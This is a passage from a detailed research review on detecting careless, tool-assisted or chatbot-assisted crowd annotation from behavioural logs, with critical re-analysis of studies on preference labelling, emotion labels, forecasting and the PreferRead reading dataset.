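Time per click was the best single predictor. Across all the images, models that used only the total time or only the number of clicks were useless, because their predictions correlated slightly negatively with actual quality. The poor result for total time may be partly due to measurement error, because Sameki and colleagues took the times from Amazon's reports and not from a log.

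### Learning from experts' behaviour

Kazai and Zitouni (2016), in *Quality Management in Crowdsourcing using Gold Judges Behavior*, used trained professional judges as the reference for good work, whereas the experiments described above used ordinary workers whose answers were right. Kazai and Zitouni logged the behaviour of both professionals and crowd workers as they judged the relevance of search results, then used the professionals' logs to help train a classifier to detect poor work.

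Kazai, Zitouni and colleagues (2015), in *Behavior-Based Evaluation Of Crowd Worker Quality*, a Microsoft patent application, explain why a requester may need trusted workers as a reference. When there are no known answers, looking for workers whose behaviour differs from the crowd's average fails if many of the workers are careless. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers spend ten seconds on a task and the 40 careful ones spend 60 seconds. The average is 30 seconds, which is further from the careful workers' time than from the careless workers'. Comparing everyone with trusted workers, who also take about 60 seconds, would correctly identify the careless group.

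According to Pei and colleagues, experiments by Kazai and Zitouni showed that using the professionals' behaviour made predictions of worker quality more accurate. This result is not directly comparable with the accuracy figures above because, as Goyal and colleagues note, the classifier predicted whether a worker was an expert from that worker's full history, not whether a single judgement was correct. They add that logs of experts at work are harder to get than experts' answers, since a requester can often reuse existing answers but has to bring the experts back to record their behaviour.

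Experts and crowd workers also behave differently for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. A professional judge who has rated thousands of pages may know where to look and finish quickly, while a conscientious beginner reads everything and scrolls back to check. A classifier trained on professionals could flag the beginner for being inexperienced rather than careless. For preference labels, it might be safer to use a reference group of annotators who are known to work carefully and have a similar background to those being checked.

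### What behaviour adds to a worker's past record

*Crowdsourcing Human Annotation on Web Page Structure* (Han, Dai and colleagues, 2016) compared how well workers' behaviour and past performance predicted the quality of their work when they annotated the structure of web pages. According to Pei and colleagues' summary of the study, behaviour was the better predictor. This suggests that telemetry may be useful even when a requester already knows how well a worker has done on earlier tasks.

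Goyal and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction for relevance judgements. For workers who also appeared in the training data, the past record gave 69.6% accuracy and the best behavioural model 68.4%. A model that combined them reached 70.3%, only 0.7 percentage points more than the record alone. The results may differ between tasks because annotating the structure of a page probably takes many visible actions, whereas a relevance judgement is a single choice after some reading.

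A worker's record is also expensive to build. The 106 workers made about 38 judgements each on average. Because a tenth of the data was held out at a time, the model was trained on about 34 judgements per worker, each with the correct answer attached. Few requesters could afford that many gold questions per annotator. Behavioural telemetry is available from the first item, so its advantage is greatest for new workers, who have no record yet.

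### Moving a model to another task

A model for preference labels would probably have to be trained on another task, and there is little evidence that this works. Rzeszotarski and Kittur trained a model on their reading task, put both tasks' features on a common scale, and used the model to predict accuracy on the noun task. The correlation was 0.49, which they found surprisingly good because the tasks are so different.

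The correlation of 0.49 is also surprising because the model trained on the noun task reached only 0.33, and a model trained on a different task should not normally do better. The small number of workers may partly explain this, since a few people with consistent habits can produce a high correlation by chance when each contributes nine similar lists. If the data are treated as 21 independent observations, one per worker, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to strong.

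Halpin and Blanco (2012), in *Machine-Learning for Spammer Detection in Crowd-Sourcing*, tested how well spammer detection transferred between two relevance tasks, in both directions. The queries in the simpler task were names, such as "Hugh Downs", and those in the harder task described lists, such as astronauts who had walked on the Moon. Three experts marked as spammers 32 of the 242 workers on the simpler task and 25 of the 89 on the harder one. "Spammers" here includes people who tried but lacked the ability as well as those who did not try.

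Within each task, their best classifier was more than 96% accurate. Its five features included both behavioural measures (the average time and the number of tasks completed) and the worker's scores on gold questions. But the experts had used the same features to decide who was a spammer, so the classifier mainly had to reproduce the experts' rule, which is much easier than detecting bad work independently.

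The classifier was less accurate on the task it had not been trained on. When trained on the harder task, it was 88.8% accurate on the simpler one, against a baseline of 87%. When trained on the simpler task, it was 82.6% accurate on the harder one, against a baseline of 72%. Halpin and Blanco conclude that a model trained on harder tasks can be used on simpler ones, but not the reverse. The gains over the baseline suggest the opposite, since they were less than two points on the simpler task and more than ten on the harder one. Decision trees were less accurate than the baseline in both directions.

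### The size of the gain

Accuracy figures from different experiments are hard to compare because the baselines differ. One way to put them on a common scale is to ask what share of the baseline's errors a model removes:

share of errors removed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A value of 0% means the model is no better than the baseline, and 100% means it makes no mistakes. The measure does not apply to experiments that predicted a score, so the table gives their correlations instead.

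| Task | Data | Model | Split | Result | Baseline | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking nouns (Rzeszotarski and Kittur) | 185 lists, 21 workers | Decision tree | By submission | 83.2% | 62.7% | 55% |
| Ticking nouns, without click features | Same | Decision tree | By submission | 78.3% | 62.7% | 42% |
| Cheating on image tags | 114 submissions, 52 workers | Decision tree | By submission | 93.0% | 85.1% | 53% |
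| Reading questions | 63 submissions, 45 workers | Regression | By submission | r = 0.26 | r = 0 | – |
| Judging relevance (Goyal and colleagues) | 3,984 judgements, 106 workers | Random forest | By worker | 68.8% | 65.6% | 9% |
| Drawing single boxes (Pei and colleagues) | 200 images, 258 workers | Random forest | By image | 70.0% | 60.8% | 23% |
| All boxes in an image | Same | Random forest | By image | 83.4% | 66.3% | 51% |
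| All boxes by a worker | Same, 100 workers in training | Random forest | By worker | About 80% | 72.0% | 29% |
| Tracing outlines (Sameki and colleagues) | 2,025 outlines, workers not stated | Linear regression | Not stated | r = 0.27 | r = 0 | – |

The models remove about half of the errors on the noun, tagging and whole-image tasks. Workers complete these tasks by ticking nouns, typing tags and drawing a box with the pointer, and the script records these actions. A worker who cuts corners has to leave some of them out. On the relevance task, the work consists of reading and deciding, and the models remove only 9% of the errors.

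The largest gains in the table all come from tests with the same workers in the training and test data, so leakage could account for some of the difference between tasks, though probably not most of it. On the relevance task, the gain was equally small for familiar and new workers, so the stricter split does not explain the weak result there. In the box-drawing task, the 29% result for judging whole workers shows that behaviour while drawing can be informative about new workers, although judging all of a worker's boxes together is easier than judging each image.

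More data might help, but perhaps only with different models. Pei and colleagues got 69.6% accuracy on single boxes with 40 training images and 70.0% with 160. They and Goyal and colleagues each tried a neural network designed for sequences, which did no better than their other models, and both teams blamed limited data. Goyal and colleagues expect that companies with much larger collections of logs could make neural networks work. Those companies would still need known answers to train the networks on.

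Preference labelling is more like the relevance task than any other in the table. In both, the annotator reads a long text and then chooses with one click. A click on response A looks the same whether or not the annotator has read response B. A gain like the 9% on relevance judgements is therefore more realistic for preference labelling than the roughly 50% on nouns, tags and boxes.

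## Spotting suspicious work when no answer is correct

Honest workers can give different answers when they label emotions, rate videos or choose between two AI outputs, so researchers can't count wrong labels the way they did in the experiments with known answers. For these tasks, they use telemetry to predict whether a worker behaved like someone doing the job honestly, rather than whether the label is right. They still need a standard to test the detector against, such as the judgement of someone who reads the logs. This standard differs between studies, so a detector's accuracy figure means little unless readers know which one was used.

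### Emotion labels without clicks

Pei and colleagues ran an emotion-labelling task on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight, in which 427 workers labelled 49,395 lines in 4,451 completed dialogues. They flagged a line as suspicious if the worker spent less than a set time on it, the log contained no click or key press for it, and none of its answer buttons had ever been in focus (ready to receive input). Picking an emotion by hand requires a click or key press, so a line that meets all three conditions almost certainly got its label from a tool, such as a browser extension that fills in forms.

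The rule flagged 47.8% of all lines when the time limit was a tenth of a second and 54.9% when it was half a second. The exact limit matters little because most of the flagged lines took almost no time.

To check the rule, Pei and colleagues inspected 200 lines flagged under the half-second limit and 200 unflagged lines. They judged 186 of the flagged lines and 26 of the unflagged ones suspicious, which gives the rule an accuracy of 90.0%, a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 87.7%. Calling every line suspicious would have given an accuracy of 53%.

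This 90.0% measures how often the inspectors agreed with the rule, not how many wrong labels the rule finds. The inspectors had no correct emotions to compare with, so they judged whether the work was obviously suspicious from the text, the chosen emotions and the worker's behaviour across the whole dialogue. They also saw the logs that the rule had used, which makes agreement more likely. One worker used a tool to set every line to "neutral" in 50 dialogues, spending about ten seconds on each. Pei and colleagues classed this worker as malicious but noted that "neutral" is a reasonable label for many of the lines. Deleting this worker's labels will therefore remove many correct ones, but even the correct labels are useless as evidence because the worker would have submitted them regardless of the text.

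The 14 false alarms included efficient workers who used a tool to set a default answer and then changed the lines where it was wrong. The 26 misses included people who clicked by hand in obvious patterns, choosing "anger" for every line of one dialogue and "joy" for every line of another. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would also miss a worker who clicks answers at random. This is a serious gap for preference labels, because a careless annotator can give one with a single click.

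Most of the suspicious behaviour involved tools, partly because the rule is designed to detect labels that appear without a click. Asking workers whether they used tools would not have been a good substitute for checking the logs. Of 167 workers from the two experiments who answered a follow-up survey, 40 said they used tools to work faster. Pei and colleagues found obvious signs of tool use in the logs of seven of those 40 (18%) and of 18 of the 127 who denied it (14%).

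Suspicious and normal lines often came from the same worker on the same page. In 35% of the dialogues, the rule flagged some lines and passed others. In one dialogue, a tool had set all 14 lines to "neutral", and the worker carefully revised the first three before scrolling to submit. An attention check would have accepted or rejected that dialogue as a whole. A preference page usually holds a single comparison, so the equivalent is to flag individual comparisons within a session before judging the annotator.

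### Pointer paths and forecasts

A rule about missing clicks can't catch a careless worker who does click. Mok and colleagues (2017) looked at the pointer's path as people rated video quality, another task on which honest people differ. A path might show that a rater hesitated between two scores or ran straight down one column of buttons. Somebody still has to decide which paths count as careless, and a viewer who chose a score while watching has no reason to hesitate afterwards.

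Forecasting allows a rare check on such decisions because the correct answer emerges only after the worker has responded. In *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) studied 547 Mechanical Turk workers who estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. They turned each worker's log into a sequence of actions and time gaps, counted how often each run of five consecutive elements occurred, and grouped workers with similar counts. Of the 19 resulting groups, the three largest had 104, 133 and 148 members, and the researchers merged the other 16 for comparison.

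They then looked for three signs of low quality: forecasts that strayed from the crowd's, copies of the average forecast that the site displayed, and poor written explanations. They concluded that the group of 104 consisted of low-quality workers. The evidence for this is thin:

| | Group of 104 | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the crowd's final mean | 82.0 | 87.6 to 91.2 |
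| Forecasts that exactly copied the displayed average | 3.6% | 2.5% to 2.8% |
| Average length of explanation | 70 words | 71 to 76 words |
| Average Brier score | 0.379 | 0.377 to 0.381 |

On average, the suspect group's forecasts were closer to the crowd's mean than anyone else's. Matsui and colleagues instead treated the group's wider spread as evidence against it. The difference in copying is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra copy per 100 forecasts. The sequence that most distinguished the group was opening news articles, waiting between a minute and an hour, and then making a forecast, which could just as well be careful research.

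The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. By this measure, the suspect workers were as accurate as everyone else. Matsui and colleagues point out that a worker who copies the average forecast will get an average score while adding no information, so equal accuracy does not clear the group, though it does not support the suspicion either. Preference labels have no later outcome to check them against, so a requester who excluded a similar group could not find out whether that was a mistake.

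### Sorting workers into types

Some researchers sort workers into types, because the right response depends on the cause of bad work. A requester might retrain someone who misunderstood the instructions but exclude a cheat. Pei and colleagues describe a 2011 scheme in which Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling used completion time and past accuracy to distinguish spammers, sloppy workers, incompetent workers, competent workers and diligent ones. The scheme needs past accuracy because completion time alone can't distinguish a slow, incompetent worker from a diligent one.

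*Crowd Anatomy Beyond the Good and Bad* (Gadiraju, Demartini and colleagues, 2019) defined worker types by behaviour, motivation and performance, then trained supervised models to predict a worker's type from behaviour. These models learn from workers whose type somebody has already decided, so they can only reproduce those decisions. According to Pei and colleagues, the method also assigned types page by page and counted a worker as competent if even one page was competent.

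Pei and colleagues wanted types that describe a worker's whole output, and a method that needs no labelled examples for training. They first sorted 103 of the workers in the emotion task by hand, in order to have something to test the method against:

| Type | Workers | Main criteria in the emotion task |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 39 | No suspicious lines at all |
| Malicious | 38 | Faster than half of the workers, and always filled in answers with a tool or gave many invalid ones |
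| Less competent | 20 | Slower than half of the workers, but with more suspicious lines than half of them on most dialogues |
| Inconsistent | 6 | Malicious on some dialogues but not on others |

Pei and colleagues then used K-means, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of groups with similar features, to form four groups of workers from behaviour alone. Purity is the share of workers whose type is the most common one in their group. It was 0.58 with features of whole pages and 0.67 after they added features of individual lines. Putting all 103 workers into one group would give a purity of 0.38. The groups therefore reflect the types to some extent, but even with the added features, about a third of the workers were in a group where another type was most common.

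The label "less competent" is misleading in the emotion task. In the image experiment, it meant that a worker took time over the boxes and still drew them badly. The emotion task had no errors to count, so the criterion was again suspicious behaviour. Someone who slowly and carefully corrected a tool's default answers could therefore be labelled less competent.

### How often workers use AI

An AI-generated answer can be relevant and well written but contain no information about the worker's own view. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial mediation, in which people use a language model for parts of a task such as wording or translation, from full delegation, in which software completes a study with little or no human oversight. Most measurements so far concern people who consult a chatbot, with rates ranging from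 1% to more than 80% depending on the task and platform.

Early estimates of how often crowd workers use AI came from summarising, a task that suits chatbots well. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed. The classifier labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. A month later, for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written.

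Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open questions. In the summer of 2025, their detection rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* also reports a large difference between sources of workers, in a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

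All these figures depend on a detector. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, came closer to observing ChatGPT use directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week, and matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model read the conversations that overlapped with a submission and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. Its judgements agreed with a human reader's with a kappa of 0.76.

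ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used it at least once, so surveys that ask people whether they have ever used it give a much higher figure than the share of submissions affected. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and leaving them out reduced the overall rate to 0.4%.

The true rate could be higher, because about three quarters of the 408 also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those conversations. It could also be lower, because they had selected regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker. The 1% may not apply to preference labelling, which involves more reading than many surveys.

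Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the conversation showed that the study prohibited AI, but the worker was still paid each time.

### What pasting, typing and window changes reveal

The most obvious sign of chatbot use is a block of text that appears all at once, which is logged as a paste event. Some logging scripts also save the pasted text. But people paste for other reasons too. In the June 2023 experiment, workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often phrases from the abstract. At its stricter setting, the classifier labelled 15 of those 41 as AI-written, and none of the five that workers had typed in full.

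The text a worker pastes is more revealing than the fact that they pasted. For each summary that involved pasting, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West measured the longest passage it shared word for word with the abstract. In 13 summaries, this passage was shorter than a tenth of the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of them as AI-written. This suggests that the workers pasted a chatbot's output rather than parts of the abstract.

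Xu and Malkin flagged participants who had copied a survey passage of at least ten words and also pasted in outside text. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once per open question or admitted to using AI. They did not flag participants for a single copy or paste alone, since 31% of participants had copied or pasted at least once.

They then tested whether simpler signals could identify the same people. One signal flagged participants who left the survey's window at least as often as there were open questions. It was 79.9% accurate, but flagging nobody would have been 76.9% accurate, because 153 of the 199 participants were not suspected of using AI. The reported accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, imply that the signal caught 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged 18 others.

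The published figures allow a rough comparison of three signals:

| Signal | Standard | AI-assisted answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pasting, Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Text classifier | 15 of 15 | 26 of 31 |
| Copying text, Prolific, 2023 | Text classifier | About 49 of 56 | About 40 of 112 |
| Frequent window changes, both platforms, 2025 | Paste rules and admissions | 24 of 46 | 18 of 153 |

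The standard in each row is itself a detector that makes mistakes, so these rates measure agreement between two imperfect methods. Workers' own admissions are not a reliable standard either. In a second Prolific experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence that 31 had used AI, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of the 31 admitted it. Xu and Malkin tried to create a reliable standard by telling some of 88 student volunteers to use AI and others not to, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the data to be useful. For example, the students did not browse other websites during the survey.

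Speed is a poor sign of AI use, although it is popular among the researchers Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds and everyone else took a median of 372, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more common in submissions that took longer. Velutharambath and colleagues argue that very fast answers should be excluded anyway, because they are evidence of low effort, whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but excluding fast answers will not remove the people who consult a chatbot.

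Evidence on typing rhythm is scarcer. The idea is that people composing a sentence pause, delete and rephrase, while people copying one out type more evenly. Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in the timing of key presses. They left a fuller comparison of rhythms to future work and give no error rate for it. Click counts did not help them either, as suspected AI users averaged 72 clicks and the rest averaged 69. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) built a tool that analyses keystrokes and applied it to 928 participants in three Prolific studies, but pasted text was again one of the reasons for a flag.

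A requester could block pasting but would lose the best signal. In the experiment with 720 people, estimated AI use fell from 28% to 16% when Veselovsky and colleagues both asked workers not to use AI and blocked pasting. They warn that such measures can make the remaining use harder to detect. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data were also missing for 14% of the responses, another sign of trouble because the logger had worked for everyone in the other versions of the survey.

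### A click compared with a written justification

These methods have almost nothing to examine when the task is only to choose a preference label, because annotators don't type or paste any text. Their click is the same whether they made the decision themselves or took it from a chatbot. The log may show that an annotator copied the two responses or left the window, but honest annotators also do this, for example to check a fact. Where the rules allow web searches but not AI tools, as for HelpSteer3-Preference, a change of window looks the same in both cases.

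People use AI even on questions that require no writing. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 53% of the AI-assisted submissions included help with a choice, rating or other fixed-form answer, and 55% included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. Prolific's optional AI-assistance detector screens only open questions.

If annotators also write a justification, as they do for HelpSteer3-Preference, the log can include pastes, deletions and typing times, and the requester has a text to read. One or two sentences are a small sample, but an annotator writes them for every comparison, so a habit of pasting in outside text would be easy to see over 100 comparisons. Looking across comparisons suits the pattern that Sehgal and colleagues found, in which a few people accounted for most of the AI use. They recommend combining evidence about a worker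 across studies.

An AI-written justification does not show who made the choice. An annotator may read both responses, decide, and ask a chatbot only to polish the wording. Another may choose a label carelessly and have a chatbot write a fluent justification for it. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of their participants did something similar, using AI for the open questions and clicking through the rest without paying attention. Their study included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. Three commercial chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others.

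Software can now imitate attentive respondents, so a log that looks like careful work is not proof that a person did it.

One alternative uses the labels and ignores behaviour. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, start from the fact that two people who read the same responses should agree more often than chance. Simple agreement is not enough, because two people who copy from similar chatbots also agree. The requester therefore gets a language model to label the items and looks separately at the items to which it gave the same answer. Within each set, the score is

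score = agreement with a colleague on the same item − agreement across two different items

Suppose the model chose A on every item in a set, and a careful colleague chose A on 70% of them. An annotator who copies the model always answers A, and so agrees with the colleague 70% of the time, whether their answers are compared on the same items or on mismatched ones. The score is the difference between those two rates, which here is zero. A second careful annotator who also chose A on 70% of the items might agree with the colleague on 80% of the same items but only 58% of mismatched ones (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), for a score of 0.22.

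Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. They assumed that all the original annotators were honest, and they took the requester's labels from the same model that the cheats copied. Labels from a different model often left much more of the agreement between cheats and honest annotators unexplained. The method also needs several annotators per item, and it would give a low score to a careful annotator whose tastes had nothing in common with the others'.

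## What annotators read before choosing a response

De Langis and colleagues built PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 response pairs, using a labelling page that blurs text until the annotator moves the pointer over it. Each pair has three preference labels, and for each label the dataset records roughly which words the annotator read, in what order and for how long. Researchers can use it to directly test the assumption that annotators who read less give worse labels.

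### The PreferRead experiment

The pairs come from the "helpful" part of Helpful-Harmless, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers and described in 2022. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items and any pair in which both responses had fewer than three words. In their sample, the prompts averaged 84 words and the two responses together averaged 272.

The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific with approval ratings of at least 95%, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses. They asked the annotators to read as normally as possible, but also to read the conversation and both responses carefully. The annotators then chose the more helpful response in each pair and picked a reason from a short list.

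The study treats the prompt and the two responses as three sections and describes each trial with five main measures:

| Measure | Definition | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | Returning to a section after reading another one | 54% of trials |
| Loop | Going back and forth between the two responses | 17.7% of trials |
| Path length | Number of moves between sections before the choice | 2.47 on average |
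| Time per word | Reading time on both responses, per word | See the next table |
| Word coverage | Share of words under the pointer for at least 160 milliseconds | 55% of response words, 59% of prompt words |

An annotator who reads the prompt, then response A, then response B makes two moves. Going back to A is a third move and counts as re-reading. The definition of a loop is less clear, because de Langis and colleagues require at least one back-and-forth in one passage of their paper and at least two in another.

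Annotators re-read the response they later chose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected one in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, perhaps as a last check. Few people re-read in all ten trials or in none, so re-reading depends on the item as well as on personal habit. Re-reading was no more common when the two responses were similar in meaning.

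Many annotators made up their minds before reaching the end of a response. They rarely skipped the opening but skipped more and more words towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response and 15.6 of the chosen one, even though the chosen responses were slightly longer. Stopping early can be sensible, because a response that gets the question wrong in its first sentence seldom improves, but the annotator may miss a serious error in the last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest that requesters could add comprehension questions about the later parts of the responses.

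Readers normally skip many short and predictable words, so coverage of 55% is not necessarily low, even for people who had been told to read carefully. In an earlier laboratory study, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read and judged AI responses. These people worked under supervision and all had at least a master's degree, yet their eyes passed over 51% of the words without stopping. A requester who expected coverage close to 100% would therefore flag nearly everyone.

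### How often the annotators agreed

The three annotators of a pair often disagreed. De Langis and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Like kappa, alpha corrects agreement for chance, but it can handle more than two annotators:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If annotators chose at random between two options, picking each about equally often, they would disagree in half of all comparisons between them. An alpha of 0.25 therefore implies that they disagree in about 37% of comparisons and agree in about 63%.

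The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time. Each original label came from a single crowd worker, who may have been wrong or had different tastes, so this figure does not measure accuracy. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic did not select those workers by how well they agreed with others, and banned only a small number for very poor work. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the workers 63% of the time.

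Other groups of annotators have done little better on similar material. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course label 720 Helpful-Harmless items after an hour of training. Two annotators labelled each item and could choose either response or "no preference". The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of items and preferred opposite responses on 19%, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. In the laboratory study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, participants matched the original labels of a different dataset in 58% of trials, even though the researchers had picked the responses that the original annotators ranked furthest apart and let participants skip unfamiliar topics. Low agreement in PreferRead is therefore weak evidence that its annotators were careless.

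### Reading behaviour and agreement

To relate reading to agreement, de Langis and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who chose the same response with pairs who chose different ones.

| Measure | Pairs who agreed | Pairs who disagreed | Test result | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common | χ² = 11.25, p = 0.001 | φ ≈ 0.06 |
| Loops | Less common | More common | χ² = 9.42, p = 0.002 | φ ≈ 0.06 |
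| Path length | 2.42 moves | 2.56 moves | t = 3.3, p = 0.001 | d ≈ 0.12 |
| Time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | t = 2.73, p = 0.006 | d ≈ 0.10 |
| Word coverage | 0.58 | 0.57 | t = 0.4, p = 0.683 | d ≈ 0.02 |

The last column contains estimates from the published test values, since the study gives no effect sizes. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, it follows from t:

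d ≈ t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Three annotators per item form three pairs, so 1,000 items give about 3,000 pairs. If 63% of the pairs agreed, about 1,890 agreed and 1,110 disagreed, and the square root of (1/1,890 + 1/1,110) is 0.038. Each φ value is the square root of χ²/3,000 and ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The actual counts are slightly smaller because some trials were excluded.

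By the usual conventions, all of these effects are small or negligible. The difference in reading speed adds up to about six seconds over two responses of average length. If reading times follow a bell curve, a d of 0.10 means that a randomly chosen disagreeing pair would be slower than a randomly chosen agreeing pair about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is too weak for a requester to use in judging a single label.

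The results for re-reading and loops seem to conflict, because going back and forth between two responses involves re-reading them. A single return to the preferred response may confirm a decision, while repeated switching may mean that the annotator can't decide. De Langis and colleagues likewise interpret re-reading as review and loops as indecision. They also suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as potentially unsure, which fits their result for loops better than their result for re-reading.

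### Testing the simple rule

In PreferRead, pairs of annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed, and covered almost exactly as much of the text. If disagreement is a sign of bad labels, these results don't support the simple rule that annotators who read faster or cover less of the text give worse labels. A requester who rejected the fastest readers would, on average, be rejecting people who agreed slightly more often with others.

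There is also little evidence that slow reading means a worse label. Annotators take longer to compare two responses of similar quality, and careful annotators disagree about which is better, so slow reading may reflect a close choice.

The p-values also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 3,000 pairs as independent. When three people choose between two responses, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. Each person also labels ten items and appears in two pairs for each, so one slow reader contributes to 20 pairs. If this dependence halved the effective number of pairs, the t value for reading speed would drop from 2.73 to about 1.9, just short of significance.

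Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that their labels are correct, since two annotators who both pick the longer response without reading either will agree. Careful annotators will disagree when their tastes differ. Nor does attention guarantee good judgement, as one item in PreferRead shows. The prompt was a request for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other strayed into claiming that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. An annotator spent a long time on the words about the weapon and then chose that response. The log shows that the annotator had noticed the strange passage, but a requester might still doubt the label.

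Disagreement can also depend on how the question is asked. The annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study compared responses and also rated the same responses one at a time. The items they disagreed on in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed on in the other, with a correlation of only 0.2. If the same people disagree about different items when the format changes, a disagreement is weak evidence of how diligent either person was.

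PreferRead may also have contained too few careless annotators to test the rule properly, because De Langis and colleagues recruited only people with good records and had already excluded trials with coverage below 10%. The blurred page also changes behaviour. Annotators cannot glance over a whole response to judge its structure, and they know the page responds to every movement. Someone who would skim an ordinary page may read more here, or give up sooner because uncovering the text is tedious.

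Comparing averages could miss even a noticeable minority of careless trials. Suppose that 5% of the remaining trials were random guesses with 20% coverage, and that careful annotators covered 60%. A guess agrees with another annotator half the time. If overall agreement were still 63%, guesses would make up about 4.0% of the trials in agreeing pairs and 6.8% of those in disagreeing pairs, so average coverage would be about 58.4% and 57.3%, respectively. This experiment could have missed a gap that small. PreferRead therefore contradicts the idea that reading less generally makes a label worse, but it doesn't rule out that the very lowest coverage is a useful warning sign.

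Average coverage also does not show how an annotator divided their reading between the two responses. An annotator who reads 57% of each response can have the same average as one who reads nearly all of one and hardly any of the other, but the second pattern is far more worrying in a comparison. The published agreement tests do not separate the two cases.

De Langis and colleagues propose flagging abnormally fast reading as potentially low-quality work, but they did not test such a flag. They did not train a model to predict bad labels for new annotators, or train a reward model on a dataset with suspicious labels removed. Their results describe associations within one dataset and include no detection rate to compare with those from tasks with known answers.

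### Switching between options as a sign of doubt

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), a later eye-tracking study, supports the link between switching and indecision. In a laboratory, 30 people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high after each choice.

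The researchers trained models to separate high-confidence choices from the rest and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Always guessing the more common class would be correct 55.0% of the time. A model that used only the number of times the eyes moved from one image to the other was correct 66.1% of the time, making about 25% fewer errors than this baseline. A model that used only response time reached 58.1%, with about 7% fewer errors than the baseline. A model that used all the gaze measurements reached 62.4%, which was worse than using the number of eye movements alone.

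Uncertain choices also took longer, which left more time for switching, so Papadopoulos and colleagues checked how often people switched per second. The rate was 0.38 when their confidence was low and 0.31 when it was high. The order in which people look therefore provides information about doubt beyond the total time.

But doubt differs from carelessness, because a conscientious annotator is often unsure about a close pair and someone who glances at the brighter image and clicks may feel certain. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving uncertain choices less weight, removing them or sending them for a second review, but they did not measure whether the uncertain labels were worse. Applying their result to text would also require a way to track when the reader moves from one response to the other.

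### Predicting the choice instead of its quality

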